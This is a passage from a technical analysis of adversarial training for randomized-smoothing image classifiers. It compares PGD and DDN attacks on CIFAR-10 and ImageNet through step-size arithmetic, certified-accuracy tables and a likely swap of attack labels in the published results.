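Once the direction has settled, the perturbation alternates between crossing the decision boundary and falling short of it. An increase in length followed by a decrease multiplies the length by $(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 0.05$ this factor is 0.9975, so each pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25% until even the longer of its two lengths falls short of the boundary. This fine search is useful only if the attack has first reached the boundary.

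Rony and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.05$ for runs of 100 steps. The smallest change to an ordinary digital image is one brightness level in one pixel value, which has length 1/255. So that the search could find a change this small, they required that $\rho$ be able to fall from 1 to below 3/510, or about 0.006, during the run. Solving $(1-\gamma)^{T} = 3/510$ with $T = 100$ gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.05. The same equation gives 0.40 for ten steps and 0.92 for two.

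Salman and colleagues kept the original settings, with a starting length of 1, $\gamma = 0.05$, and a step length $\alpha_k$ that falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. They report good results with very few iterations compared with the original paper. The starting length can also be changed. The DDN wrapper in SecML-Torch, a library for testing models against attacks, sets it to 8/255, or about 0.03, by default. Ten increases of 5% would raise that to only 0.05.

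### What DDN did with 100 steps

In the original evaluation, Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack on undefended networks. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and measured the mean length of the successful perturbations, so a lower number means a better attack.

| Attack | Mean length, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Mean length, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 0.154 | 1,793 | 0.469 |
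| DDN, 100 steps | 0.150 | 4.7 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 300 steps | 0.149 | 14.2 | 0.375 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 47.6 | 0.362 |

Increasing DDN from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced the mean perturbation by only 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and by less than 6% on ImageNet, where the 100-step attack had also failed on 0.4% of the images. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN did even at 1,000 steps, with a mean of 1.40 compared with 1.42.

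At these distances, ten steps can leave DDN's perturbation much longer than necessary. Suppose an image's nearest misclassified point is 0.15 away. DDN begins at length 1, lengthens the perturbation to 1.05 because the clean image is correctly classified, and then needs 38 consecutive reductions to reach 0.15. After ten steps, the perturbation could be no shorter than 0.66, more than four times the distance to that point.

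Rony and colleagues also used DDN for adversarial training, without smoothing. They ran 100 steps on each image, shortened the perturbation to a maximum length if necessary (1 on CIFAR-10), and trained on the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network normally for 200 epochs, then on adversarial examples for 30 more. Against three attacks with perturbations of length up to 0.5, this network had 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for one released by Mądry's group.

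That result is encouraging for nearest-point training, but the comparison is confounded. The two networks had different architectures, and Mądry and colleagues' own 2017 experiments had limited the change to each pixel, not the $\ell_2$ length. If the released network was trained that way, it was tested against a type of attack it had not been trained on. The result is also for a 100-step search, which found nearly the shortest perturbations it could, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a two-step search.

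### The arithmetic of two to ten steps

With $\gamma = 0.05$, DDN's length after $T$ steps must lie between $0.95^T$ and $1.05^T$. The table gives this range and PGD's step length for every step count that Salman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It also gives the combined length of all steps after the first, which roughly measures how much the attack can still change direction.

| Steps $T$ | PGD step length | PGD, later steps combined | DDN length range | DDN, later steps combined |
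|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\epsilon$ | $1.00\epsilon$ | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | $0.50\epsilon$ | $1.50\epsilon$ | 0.81 to 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 6 | $0.33\epsilon$ | $1.67\epsilon$ | 0.74 to 1.34 | 2.03 |
| 8 | $0.25\epsilon$ | $1.75\epsilon$ | 0.66 to 1.48 | 3.04 |
| 10 | $0.20\epsilon$ | $1.80\epsilon$ | 0.60 to 1.63 | 4.05 |

The largest budget on CIFAR-10 was 2. DDN needs 15 steps to grow from 1 to 2 at 5% per step, so an attack with ten steps or fewer cannot reach that budget. On ImageNet the largest budget was 4, which would take 29 steps to reach, but Salman and colleagues ran DDN for two steps.

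In a two-step DDN run on an image that the classifier gets right, the first step follows the gradient and gives a perturbation of length 1.05. The second step changes the length to 0.9975 if that point is misclassified and to 1.1025 otherwise. The lower end of the range, 0.90, is possible only for an image that the classifier got wrong before the attack began.

In two-step DDN, the second step hardly changes the perturbation's direction. Salman and colleagues state that the step length falls to 0.01 in the last iteration, which here is the second. A step that short turns a perturbation of length 1.05 by about half a degree at most. Some implementations of cosine annealing reach the minimum only after the final step. The second step length would then be about 0.5, and a perpendicular gradient would turn the perturbation by about 26 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for PGD's second step. On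 either schedule, two-step DDN depends mostly on a single gradient and uses its second step largely to adjust the length by 5%.

The difference between the attacks is easy to see when the decision boundary is flat. In this example, the gradient points straight at the boundary from everywhere nearby, so the direction is right from the first step. The next table gives the length of the perturbation each attack returns for boundaries at four distances. The DDN columns assume a cap of 2.

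| Distance to boundary | PGD, $\epsilon = 1$ | PGD, $\epsilon = 2$ | DDN, 2 steps | DDN, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | none found | 1.55 |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | none found | none found |

PGD returns a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in every row, whatever the number of steps. Extra steps help it only where the boundary or the loss surface is curved and the first gradient points the wrong way. DDN's results change with the number of steps even in this ideal case. With two steps, it returns perturbations of about the same length for boundaries at 0.30 and 1.02, so the length does not reflect the distance to either. With ten steps, the lengths begin to differ, and DDN also crosses the boundary at 1.50.

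DDN with two steps is therefore closer to a PGD attack with $\epsilon \approx 1$ than to a search for the nearest misclassified point, so Ding and colleagues' argument about margins applies to it only weakly.

### Failures, caps and the value of γ

The published DDN algorithm returns the misclassified point closest to the original image, but doesn't specify what to return if it finds none. This hardly matters with 100 steps on an undefended network, where the attack rarely failed. With two steps, the attack fails on every image whose decision boundary is more than about 1.10 away in the gradient's direction, and adversarial training is meant to make such images more common.

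An implementation could handle this case in two natural ways. It could store the best perturbation found so far, starting from zero, and return the unperturbed image. Training would then use noise alone for images that are already robust and adversarial examples only for the others. Alternatively, it could return the last point, which would give robust images a perturbation of length 1.10 after two steps, or 1.63 after ten. The SmoothAdv paper does not specify either behaviour, so any explanation of DDN's results that depends on one of them is a conjecture.

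If the classifier already gets an image wrong, PGD pushes the image further into the wrong region, to the full distance $\epsilon$. DDN looks for the closest misclassified point, which in this case is the unperturbed image, so it returns the image unchanged if that image counts as a candidate. This could affect a large part of the training set at $\sigma = 1.00$, where Cohen and colleagues' classifier got fewer than half of the test images right.

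SmoothAdv also needs a rule for when an input with several noisy copies counts as misclassified. The rule could use the copies' averaged probabilities or their majority vote, which can disagree unless there is only one copy. Salman and colleagues specify only that DDN's gradient comes from the averaged probabilities.

In Rony and colleagues' training method, DDN searches without a length limit, and the method then shortens any perturbation longer than the budget $\epsilon$. For budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, this undoes the search for the right length. DDN cannot get below 0.60 in ten steps, so every nonzero perturbation would be cut to exactly $\epsilon$, and some of the shortened ones would no longer cause a misclassification. Applying the limit during the search could change the details for these small budgets, but it makes no difference for a budget of 2, which the perturbation never reaches.

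The value of $\gamma$ is the detail on which the arithmetic depends most. Microsoft's *predict.py*, a script from a later repository that attacks trained smoothed classifiers, sets $\gamma$ to 0.05 by default but then replaces it with

$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{3}{510\,\epsilon}\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is Rony and colleagues' equation with the budget in place of the starting length. At the script's default of 100 steps, the formula gives about 0.05 for $\epsilon = 1$, and the replacement is harmless. With two steps and $\epsilon = 2$, it gives 0.95, so the length would grow from 1 to 1.95 after one failure and to 3.79 after a second, far above the cap.

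Salman and colleagues report using $\gamma = 0.05$ in their training runs, and the ranges in the table above assume that value. According to the copy of their repository's instructions in kandi's *smoothing-adversarial*, the repository also stores the exact command for each released model in a file beside the weights, so anyone reproducing a model can check its settings.

### What the arithmetic predicts

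If training used the published settings, a larger budget $\epsilon$ should affect the two attacks differently. PGD perturbations grow in proportion to $\epsilon$, so classifiers trained with PGD should keep changing as $\epsilon$ goes from 0.25 to 2 and beyond. DDN perturbations should grow only until $\epsilon$ exceeds the lengths that DDN can reach. With two steps, raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 lengthens a DDN perturbation by at most 10%, so the certified accuracies should be almost the same. With ten steps, the increase can reach 63%, but only for images that far from the decision boundary, and the effect should be smaller than for PGD, where every perturbation doubles.

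On ImageNet, two-step DDN attacks with budgets of 2 and 4 are exactly the same once the ten-epoch warm-up has raised both caps above 1.10, which takes about five and a half epochs for a budget of 2 and about three for a budget of 4. The two training procedures are then identical for the rest of the 90 epochs, so any difference between the resulting classifiers should come from the early epochs or from chance.

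At a budget of 1, ImageNet training with one-step PGD and with two-step DDN should also give similar classifiers. PGD moves the image by a length of 1 along the first gradient. DDN moves it by about 1.05 in nearly the same direction, and the cap removes any excess over 1. The two attacks still differ in how they treat failures and images that were misclassified from the start, and in how much DDN's second step can change the direction.

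Extra steps should matter more for DDN than for PGD, especially at large budgets. Going from two steps to ten widens DDN's range of perturbation lengths from 0.90–1.10 to 0.60–1.63 and, for the first time, lets it meaningfully correct its direction. Two-step PGD already reaches its full length and corrects its direction once. At budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, the advantage of extra steps should shrink because the cap removes the improvement in length, leaving only the improvement in direction.

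These predictions concern the perturbations, and certified accuracy might not match them closely, because a longer perturbation is not always better for training and a weak attack can still produce useful examples. The prediction about budgets is easier to test, since it follows almost entirely from the length rule. It would be wrong if training had recomputed $\gamma$ as the later script does, because two-step DDN could then reach a cap of 2, and classifiers trained with budgets of 1 and 2 should differ clearly.

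## PGD against DDN in the original experiments

Salman and colleagues published certified accuracies for several hundred classifiers, which differ in the inner attack, its budget and its number of steps. The ImageNet results support most of the predictions about short PGD and DDN attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to use, because two sets of tables list the same numbers with the attack names swapped.

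### The grid of classifiers

Salman and colleagues used the same base classifier architectures as Cohen and colleagues, a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. They certified each classifier at the noise level they had trained it with. They varied five settings.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level $\sigma$ | 0.12, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
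| Attack budget $\epsilon$ | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| PGD steps $T$ | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 |
| DDN steps $T$ | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 |
| Noise samples $m$ | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 |
| Combinations | 640 | 24 |

The appendix lists all 24 ImageNet classifiers but only 348 of the 640 CIFAR-10 combinations. It includes every CIFAR-10 combination with one noise sample, but for two, four and eight samples it covers only two step counts per attack and leaves out four of those rows. The paper refers readers to the appendix for the accuracies of every model, so perhaps nobody trained the rest.

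### The headline accuracies

The tables below give the summary figures, in percent, from the final version of the paper, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet. "Noise only" refers to the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images without an attack.

| Radius (CIFAR-10) | Noise only | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
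| 1.25 | 17 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

| Radius (ImageNet) | Noise only | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 26 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 17 |

The gains are 12 to 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10, apart from 11 points at radius 2.0, and 7 to 11 points on ImageNet. Each entry comes from the classifier that did best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole column. The classifiers that do best at larger radii also have lower clean accuracy (accuracy at radius 0, without any attack). On ImageNet, the SmoothAdv classifier that reaches 56% at radius 0.5 has 65% clean accuracy, close to the 67% of its noise-only counterpart. The one that reaches 17% at radius 3.5 has only 35% clean accuracy, compared with 44% for its counterpart.

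Choosing the best classifier on the test set also favours the method with more classifiers, and on ImageNet SmoothAdv had 24 while noise augmentation had three. Fixing the attack to PGD with $\epsilon = 1$ and choosing only the noise level for each radius removes most of this advantage. The ImageNet accuracies in the appendix are then 54%, 43%, 37%, 26%, 21%, 18% and 14%. These still exceed the noise-only figures by 5 to 8 points, so selection accounts for only a small part of the gain.

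Salman and colleagues also convert their certificates to cover attacks that may change every pixel value by a small amount. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 2/255 gives a perturbation no longer than 0.435, so a certified radius of 0.435 covers all such changes. Their best classifier at that radius certifies 68.2% of test images, compared with 63.8% for one by Carmon and colleagues. Salman and colleagues chose theirs from all the models in their paper, including some trained with extra data. On ImageNet, the same conversion for changes of up to 1/255 gives 38.2%, compared with 28.6% for noise augmentation. In the text, they report this gain as 8.2 points, but the two figures differ by 9.6.

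### ImageNet: one-step PGD and two-step DDN

The next table gives the best certified accuracy on ImageNet for each attack, from the appendix of the June 2019 version of the paper by Salman and colleagues. Each SmoothAdv entry is the best of 12 classifiers.

| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
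| PGD, 1 step | 63 | 54 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| DDN, 2 steps | 67 | 56 | 42 | 34 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 9 |

DDN leads at radius 0.5, by 56% to 54%, and PGD leads from radius 1.0 onwards. DDN's lead is weak evidence because it amounts to 10 of the 500 test images, about one standard error, and the two attacks' results overlap. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the four DDN classifiers range from 52% to 56% and the four PGD classifiers from 45% to 54%. PGD's one-point lead at radius 1.0 is even weaker evidence.

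PGD training clearly outperforms DDN training at large radii. At radius 2.5, the four PGD classifiers with $\sigma = 1.00$ certify between 20% and 25% of images, and the four DDN classifiers certify 16% or 17%. The worst PGD classifier also beats the best DDN classifier at 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5. From 2.5 onwards, DDN training hardly improves on training with noise alone.

The attacks also respond differently to the budget. This table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet as $\epsilon$ rises.

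| | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 63 | 62 | 56 | 49 |
| PGD, $\sigma = 0.50$ | 56 | 54 | 48 | 44 |
| PGD, $\sigma = 1.00$ | 44 | 41 | 40 | 34 |
| DDN, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 66 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| DDN, $\sigma = 0.50$ | 59 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| DDN, $\sigma = 1.00$ | 44 | 46 | 45 | 44 |

Raising the budget from 0.5 to 4 lowers the PGD classifiers' clean accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The DDN classifiers show no trend, as expected if their perturbations cannot grow much beyond length 1 in two steps. This also suggests that training did not recompute DDN's parameter $\gamma$ from the budget, as the later attack script does. If it had, DDN's perturbations could have grown with the budget, and clean accuracy should have fallen as it did for PGD.

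For DDN, budgets of 2 and 4 should give identical training after the first few epochs, so these pairs of runs are in effect accidental repeats of the same experiment. Their certified accuracies differ by at most 2 points at any radius, and by about 1 point on average. Both runs in a pair use the same test images, so the differences come mainly from randomness in training and certification. PGD's 8-point lead at radius 2.5 is far larger than these differences.

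The prediction that the two attacks give similar classifiers at $\epsilon = 1$ holds for $\sigma = 0.25$, where their accuracies are within 3 points, but less well for $\sigma = 1.00$. There, PGD gives 41% clean accuracy and 14% at radius 3.5, while DDN gives 46% and 9%. This is probably because DDN returns some images unperturbed, either because the classifier already gets them wrong or, in some implementations, because the search fails. If so, DDN training is closer to noise augmentation than its perturbation lengths suggest, as the accuracies at large radii also indicate.

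### Opposite labels in the CIFAR-10 tables

The CIFAR-10 results come in two sets of tables. The single-sample tables cover classifiers trained with one noise sample. There is one table for each step count, with separate blocks of rows for PGD and DDN. The multi-sample tables each cover one attack at one step count and compare one, two, four and eight noise samples, so results for one noise sample appear in both sets.

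For the step counts that both sets cover, 64 rows appear twice with the same numbers but opposite attack names. For example, one classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 2$ and ten steps has 49% clean accuracy and 23% certified accuracy at radius 1.75. The single-sample table lists it under DDN, while the multi-sample table lists it under PGD. The conflict appears in both the June 2019 version and the final one.

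The table shows clean accuracy for ten attack steps and one noise sample. Its rows fall into two groups, flat rows where clean accuracy changes little with the budget and steep rows where it changes a lot.

| | $\epsilon = 0.25$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rows, $\sigma = 0.12$ | 84 | 81 | 76 | 75 |
| Flat rows, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 75 | 73 | 71 | 71 |
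| Flat rows, $\sigma = 0.50$ | 67 | 65 | 62 | 64 |
| Flat rows, $\sigma = 1.00$ | 49 | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| Steep rows, $\sigma = 0.12$ | 82 | 79 | 72 | 54 |
| Steep rows, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 74 | 75 | 63 | 53 |
| Steep rows, $\sigma = 0.50$ | 62 | 63 | 55 | 49 |
| Steep rows, $\sigma = 1.00$ | 49 | 47 | 46 | 40 |

The single-sample tables label the flat rows PGD and the steep rows DDN, while the multi-sample tables swap these labels. Three pieces of evidence suggest that the multi-sample labels are correct.

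The best evidence is the length of the perturbations, because it does not depend on any printed label. Going from $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 2$ doubles the length of every PGD perturbation but lengthens a two-step DDN perturbation by at most 10%. With two steps, that change lowers clean accuracy in the steep rows by 17, 11, 10 and 7 points at the four noise levels, from lowest to highest. In the flat rows, clean accuracy changes by +3, −1, 0 and −5 points. The 5-point drop fits DDN less well, but overall the flat rows behave like DDN and the steep rows like PGD.

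The ImageNet table shows the same contrast, with accuracies falling under PGD. This is limited evidence, because whatever mistake affected the CIFAR-10 labels could also have affected the ImageNet ones.

The paper's description of the budget's effect also fits the steep rows better than the flat ones. In a separate experiment with PGD, Salman and colleagues plot the best certified accuracy for each budget and observe that larger budgets lower it at small radii and raise it at large ones. In the steep rows, including those with more noise samples, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 2 lowers the best clean accuracy from 86% to 66% and raises the best accuracy at radius 2.25 from 10% to 17%. In the flat rows, the same change lowers clean accuracy from 87% to 82% and raises accuracy at radius 2.25 from 9% to 10%. The paper would probably not have plotted an effect as small as the one in the flat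 rows.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the single-sample tables have their two labels swapped. This is an inference that neither version of the paper confirms or rules out. The paper's repository contains the training and certification logs, and the log for any one of the duplicated rows should show which attack produced that row.

If the single-sample labels are instead right, DDN would be the better attack for large radii on CIFAR-10 but the worse one on ImageNet. Doubling PGD's perturbations would barely change clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although raising the budget from 1 to 2 lowers it by up to 6 points on ImageNet. Two-step DDN would lose up to 17 points from a change in budget that barely affects its perturbations. A recomputed $\gamma$ could explain DDN's loss but not why PGD has none. All of this is possible, but a single label swap is a simpler explanation than several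 coincidences.

### The two attacks on CIFAR-10

From here on, the steep rows count as PGD and the flat rows as DDN. The table below covers every budget for $\sigma = 0.5$, ten attack steps and one noise sample.

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 62 | 54 | 44 | 36 | 27 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
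| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 63 | 54 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 13 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 1$ | 55 | 51 | 45 | 38 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 2$ | 49 | 46 | 42 | 37 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| DDN, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 67 | 55 | 45 | 34 | 26 | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| DDN, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 65 | 57 | 45 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| DDN, $\epsilon = 1$ | 62 | 56 | 47 | 38 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| DDN, $\epsilon = 2$ | 64 | 53 | 45 | 37 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 11 |

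At $\epsilon = 2$, the classifier trained with DDN has 64% clean accuracy and the one trained with PGD has 49%. Both have 37% certified accuracy at radius 0.75. At larger radii PGD is higher, with 35% against 29% at radius 1.0 and 23% against 11% at 1.75. Nearly half of the images that the PGD classifier gets right have a certified radius of at least 1.75, compared with about one in six for DDN.

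At this noise level and budget, the gap appears with two, four, six, eight and ten attack steps. Across these settings, clean accuracy is between 46% and 49% for PGD-trained models and is 63% or 64% for DDN-trained models. At radius 1.75, the PGD-trained models are certified on 22% to 24% of images and the DDN-trained models on 10% to 12%.

The difference between PGD and DDN is smaller with the best budget, noise level and step count for each radius, as in the headline figures. The comparison here uses 80 classifiers per attack, each with one noise sample.

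| Radius | Best PGD | Best DDN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 46 | 44 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 32 |
| 1.25 | 31 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 19 |
| 1.75 | 24 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 13 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 10 |

The pattern on CIFAR-10 is the same as on ImageNet. DDN leads by a point or two at the smallest radii, and PGD leads by up to 9 points at the larger ones. With more noise samples, DDN's small lead disappears. Across all the CIFAR-10 tables, PGD has the highest accuracy at every radius except 0.5, where the two tie.

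The best PGD budget depends on the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.12$, where no radius above 0.46 can be certified, large budgets only reduce accuracy, which falls at radius 0.25 from 69% with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to 52% with $\epsilon = 2$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy at radius 0.75 is highest with $\epsilon = 1$ (46%). At $\sigma = 1.00$, accuracy at radius 2.25 rises from 10% with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to 16% with $\epsilon = 2$, the largest budget tested, and is still increasing there. These figures are for ten steps and one noise sample. As a rough guide, at low noise levels the budget should be somewhat larger than the radius one wants to certify. At $\sigma = 1.00$, the budgets tested don't go high enough to show which is best on CIFAR-10.

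### Equal budgets and unequal perturbations

Comparing the attacks at the same $\epsilon$ is somewhat misleading because they move images by different distances. At $\epsilon = 2$, PGD moves every image by 2 and DDN by at most 1.63. The comparison therefore mixes the question of which attack finds better directions with the question of how far the training examples should lie from the original images.

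Comparing classifiers with similar clean accuracy partly separates these questions. In the table for $\sigma = 0.5$, PGD with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and DDN with $\epsilon = 1$ have clean accuracies of 63% and 62%, and their certified accuracies are within 2 points of each other at every radius. At the other three noise levels, results for the same two budgets are within 4 points of each other. On ImageNet, PGD with $\epsilon = 0.5$ is within 2 points of DDN with $\epsilon = 2$ at the two lower noise levels, and within 4 at $\sigma = 1.00$.

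Choosing these pairs after seeing the results makes the match look better than it would otherwise. Still, the match suggests that PGD and DDN differ in these experiments mostly in how strongly they perturb the training images. Training with PGD at $\epsilon = 0.5$ could have produced much the same classifier as DDN at $\epsilon = 1$. PGD at $\epsilon = 2$ has no DDN equivalent in the grid, because no DDN setting there perturbs images that strongly.

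DDN may behave like PGD with a *smaller* budget, even though its two-step perturbations have a length of about 1, because it leaves many images unperturbed. Its average perturbation would then be shorter than PGD's even when the nonzero ones have the same length. The results for $\epsilon = 0.25$ are consistent with this. With that cap, every image that DDN perturbs should move by exactly 0.25, as with PGD, yet DDN training has a weaker effect. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.75, it gives 34% and PGD 39%. At $\sigma = 1.00$ and radius 1.0, it gives 22% and PGD 25%. Unperturbed images would explain both the ImageNet and the CIFAR-10 results, but other differences between the attacks could contribute, and the paper does not report how many images DDN left unchanged.

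This does not show that searching for the nearest misclassified point is bad for training. A fair test would let DDN run long enough to find such points, or start its search from a length suited to each dataset. It would also record the average perturbation size, so that the attacks could be compared at the same distance from the original images. The published grid instead varies the cap on perturbation size, which often has little effect on DDN.

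### Single runs, test images and versions

The tables have one row for each combination of settings and give no spread over repeated runs. Some rows also suggest that each combination was run only once. Three classifiers in the multi-sample tables have an accuracy of 9% or 10% at every radius they can certify. A classifier would score about the same by returning one class for every image, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Training evidently failed in these cases, and a repeated run would probably have replaced the results.

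Smaller failures are harder to spot. With DDN, $\sigma = 0.25$, ten steps and eight noise samples, clean accuracy is 64%, 80%, 62% and 71% as the budget rises from 0.25 to 2. The budget can't plausibly explain these swings, and the neighbouring results with four noise samples are all between 75% and 79%.

On CIFAR-10, two-step DDN produces almost the same perturbations with a budget of 1 as with a budget of 2, so the differences in accuracy between the resulting classifiers give a rough estimate of ordinary variation. Over the 24 comparisons available at the four noise levels, the average difference is 1.3 points and the largest is 5. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy is half a point or less, so most of this variation must come from training. Repeated training runs would therefore make a two-point difference between single classifiers on CIFAR-10 more convincing,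 but a larger test set would not help much.

Variation of this size also inflates figures chosen as the best of many runs. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.25 in the June 2019 version is 74%, from a classifier trained using PGD with $\sigma = 0.12$, $\epsilon = 0.25$, ten steps and four noise samples. The same settings with two or eight noise samples both give 71%. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain remains when the attack settings are fixed. PGD with $\epsilon = 0.5$, ten steps and one noise sample, with only the noise level chosen for each radius, beats the noise-only classifiers in the same tables by 3 to 11 points, compared with 9 to 16 points for the June headline figures. The rest of the gain comes partly from tuning $\epsilon$ and adding noise samples and partly from luck, but single runs cannot show how much each contributes.

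Salman and colleagues changed their headline figures between the June 2019 version and the final one. Both sets are below, for the radii where the change matters most.

| | June 2019 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, radius 1.0, SmoothAdv | 43 | 45 |
| ImageNet, radius 2.5, SmoothAdv | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.25, SmoothAdv | 74 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 2.25, SmoothAdv | 17 | 16 |
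| CIFAR-10, radius 2.25, noise only | 8 | 4 |

The SmoothAdv figures change by at most 2 points. The noise-only figure at radius 2.25 halves, which increases SmoothAdv's advantage there from 9 to 12 points. The detailed tables in the final version still contain the older numbers, so its summary gives 45% for ImageNet at radius 1.0 while the best classifier in its appendix has 43%. The paper does not explain the changes. The June version is also inconsistent about the ImageNet budgets, which are 0.25 to 2 in its text and 0.5 to 4 in its table. The final text matches the table.

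Changes of 1 or 2 points could erase DDN's lead at small radii, so these experiments cannot establish that DDN is better there. Changes of this size are too small to overturn PGD's lead at large radii, which appears on both datasets and at every step count. On CIFAR-10, PGD's lead depends on assuming that the single-sample labels were swapped, but on ImageNet PGD leads without that correction.

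## Few steps against many, and the cost of each

With PGD, ten attack steps give about the same certified accuracy as two. DDN improves from two steps to four, then levels off. Extra noise samples help PGD more than extra steps do, but mainly at large attack budgets. These results come from the CIFAR-10 tables that Salman and colleagues published in 2019, with the attack labels corrected.

### Accuracy from two steps to ten

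The first table gives certified accuracy, in percent, for classifiers trained with a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ and one noise sample.

| | $T=2$ | $T=4$ | $T=6$ | $T=8$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\sigma=0.25$, radius 0.75 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| PGD, $\sigma=0.50$, radius 1.0 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| PGD, $\sigma=0.50$, radius 1.5 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| DDN, $\sigma=0.25$, radius 0.75 | 35 | 42 | 41 | 44 | 43 |
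| DDN, $\sigma=0.50$, radius 1.0 | 25 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| DDN, $\sigma=0.50$, radius 1.5 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

Each entry comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two means little. Averaging over many classifiers removes much of this variation, so the next table averages accuracy over all 20 combinations of noise level and nonzero published radius that the classifiers can certify. Classifiers trained on noise alone average 27.7 on this measure.

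| | $T=2$ | $T=4$ | $T=6$ | $T=8$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon=0.25$ | 32.4 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| PGD, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 33.7 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| PGD, $\epsilon=1$ | 34.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| PGD, $\epsilon=2$ | 32.7 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| PGD, all budgets | 33.4 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| DDN, $\epsilon=0.25$ | 30.1 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 29.9 |
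| DDN, $\epsilon=0.5$ | 30.0 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| DDN, $\epsilon=1$ | 29.9 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| DDN, $\epsilon=2$ | 30.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 31.7 |
| DDN, all budgets | 30.2 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.7 |

PGD's averages over all budgets stay within about 0.2 points of each other. DDN gains 1.4 points between two steps and four, and almost nothing after that. Its best average, 33.0 with ten steps and $\epsilon=1$, is lower than the averages two-step PGD reaches with a budget of 0.5 or 1. Part of this difference comes from DDN's weaker perturbations, so the gap doesn't show that DDN finds worse directions.

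ImageNet offers no such comparison, because each attack had only one step count there.

### Why extra steps do so little for PGD

Two-step PGD moves the image the full distance $\epsilon$ and corrects its direction once. Ten-step PGD ends at or near the same distance but follows the gradient in shorter steps. The extra steps can find a much better point only if the gradient changes direction sharply within the ball.

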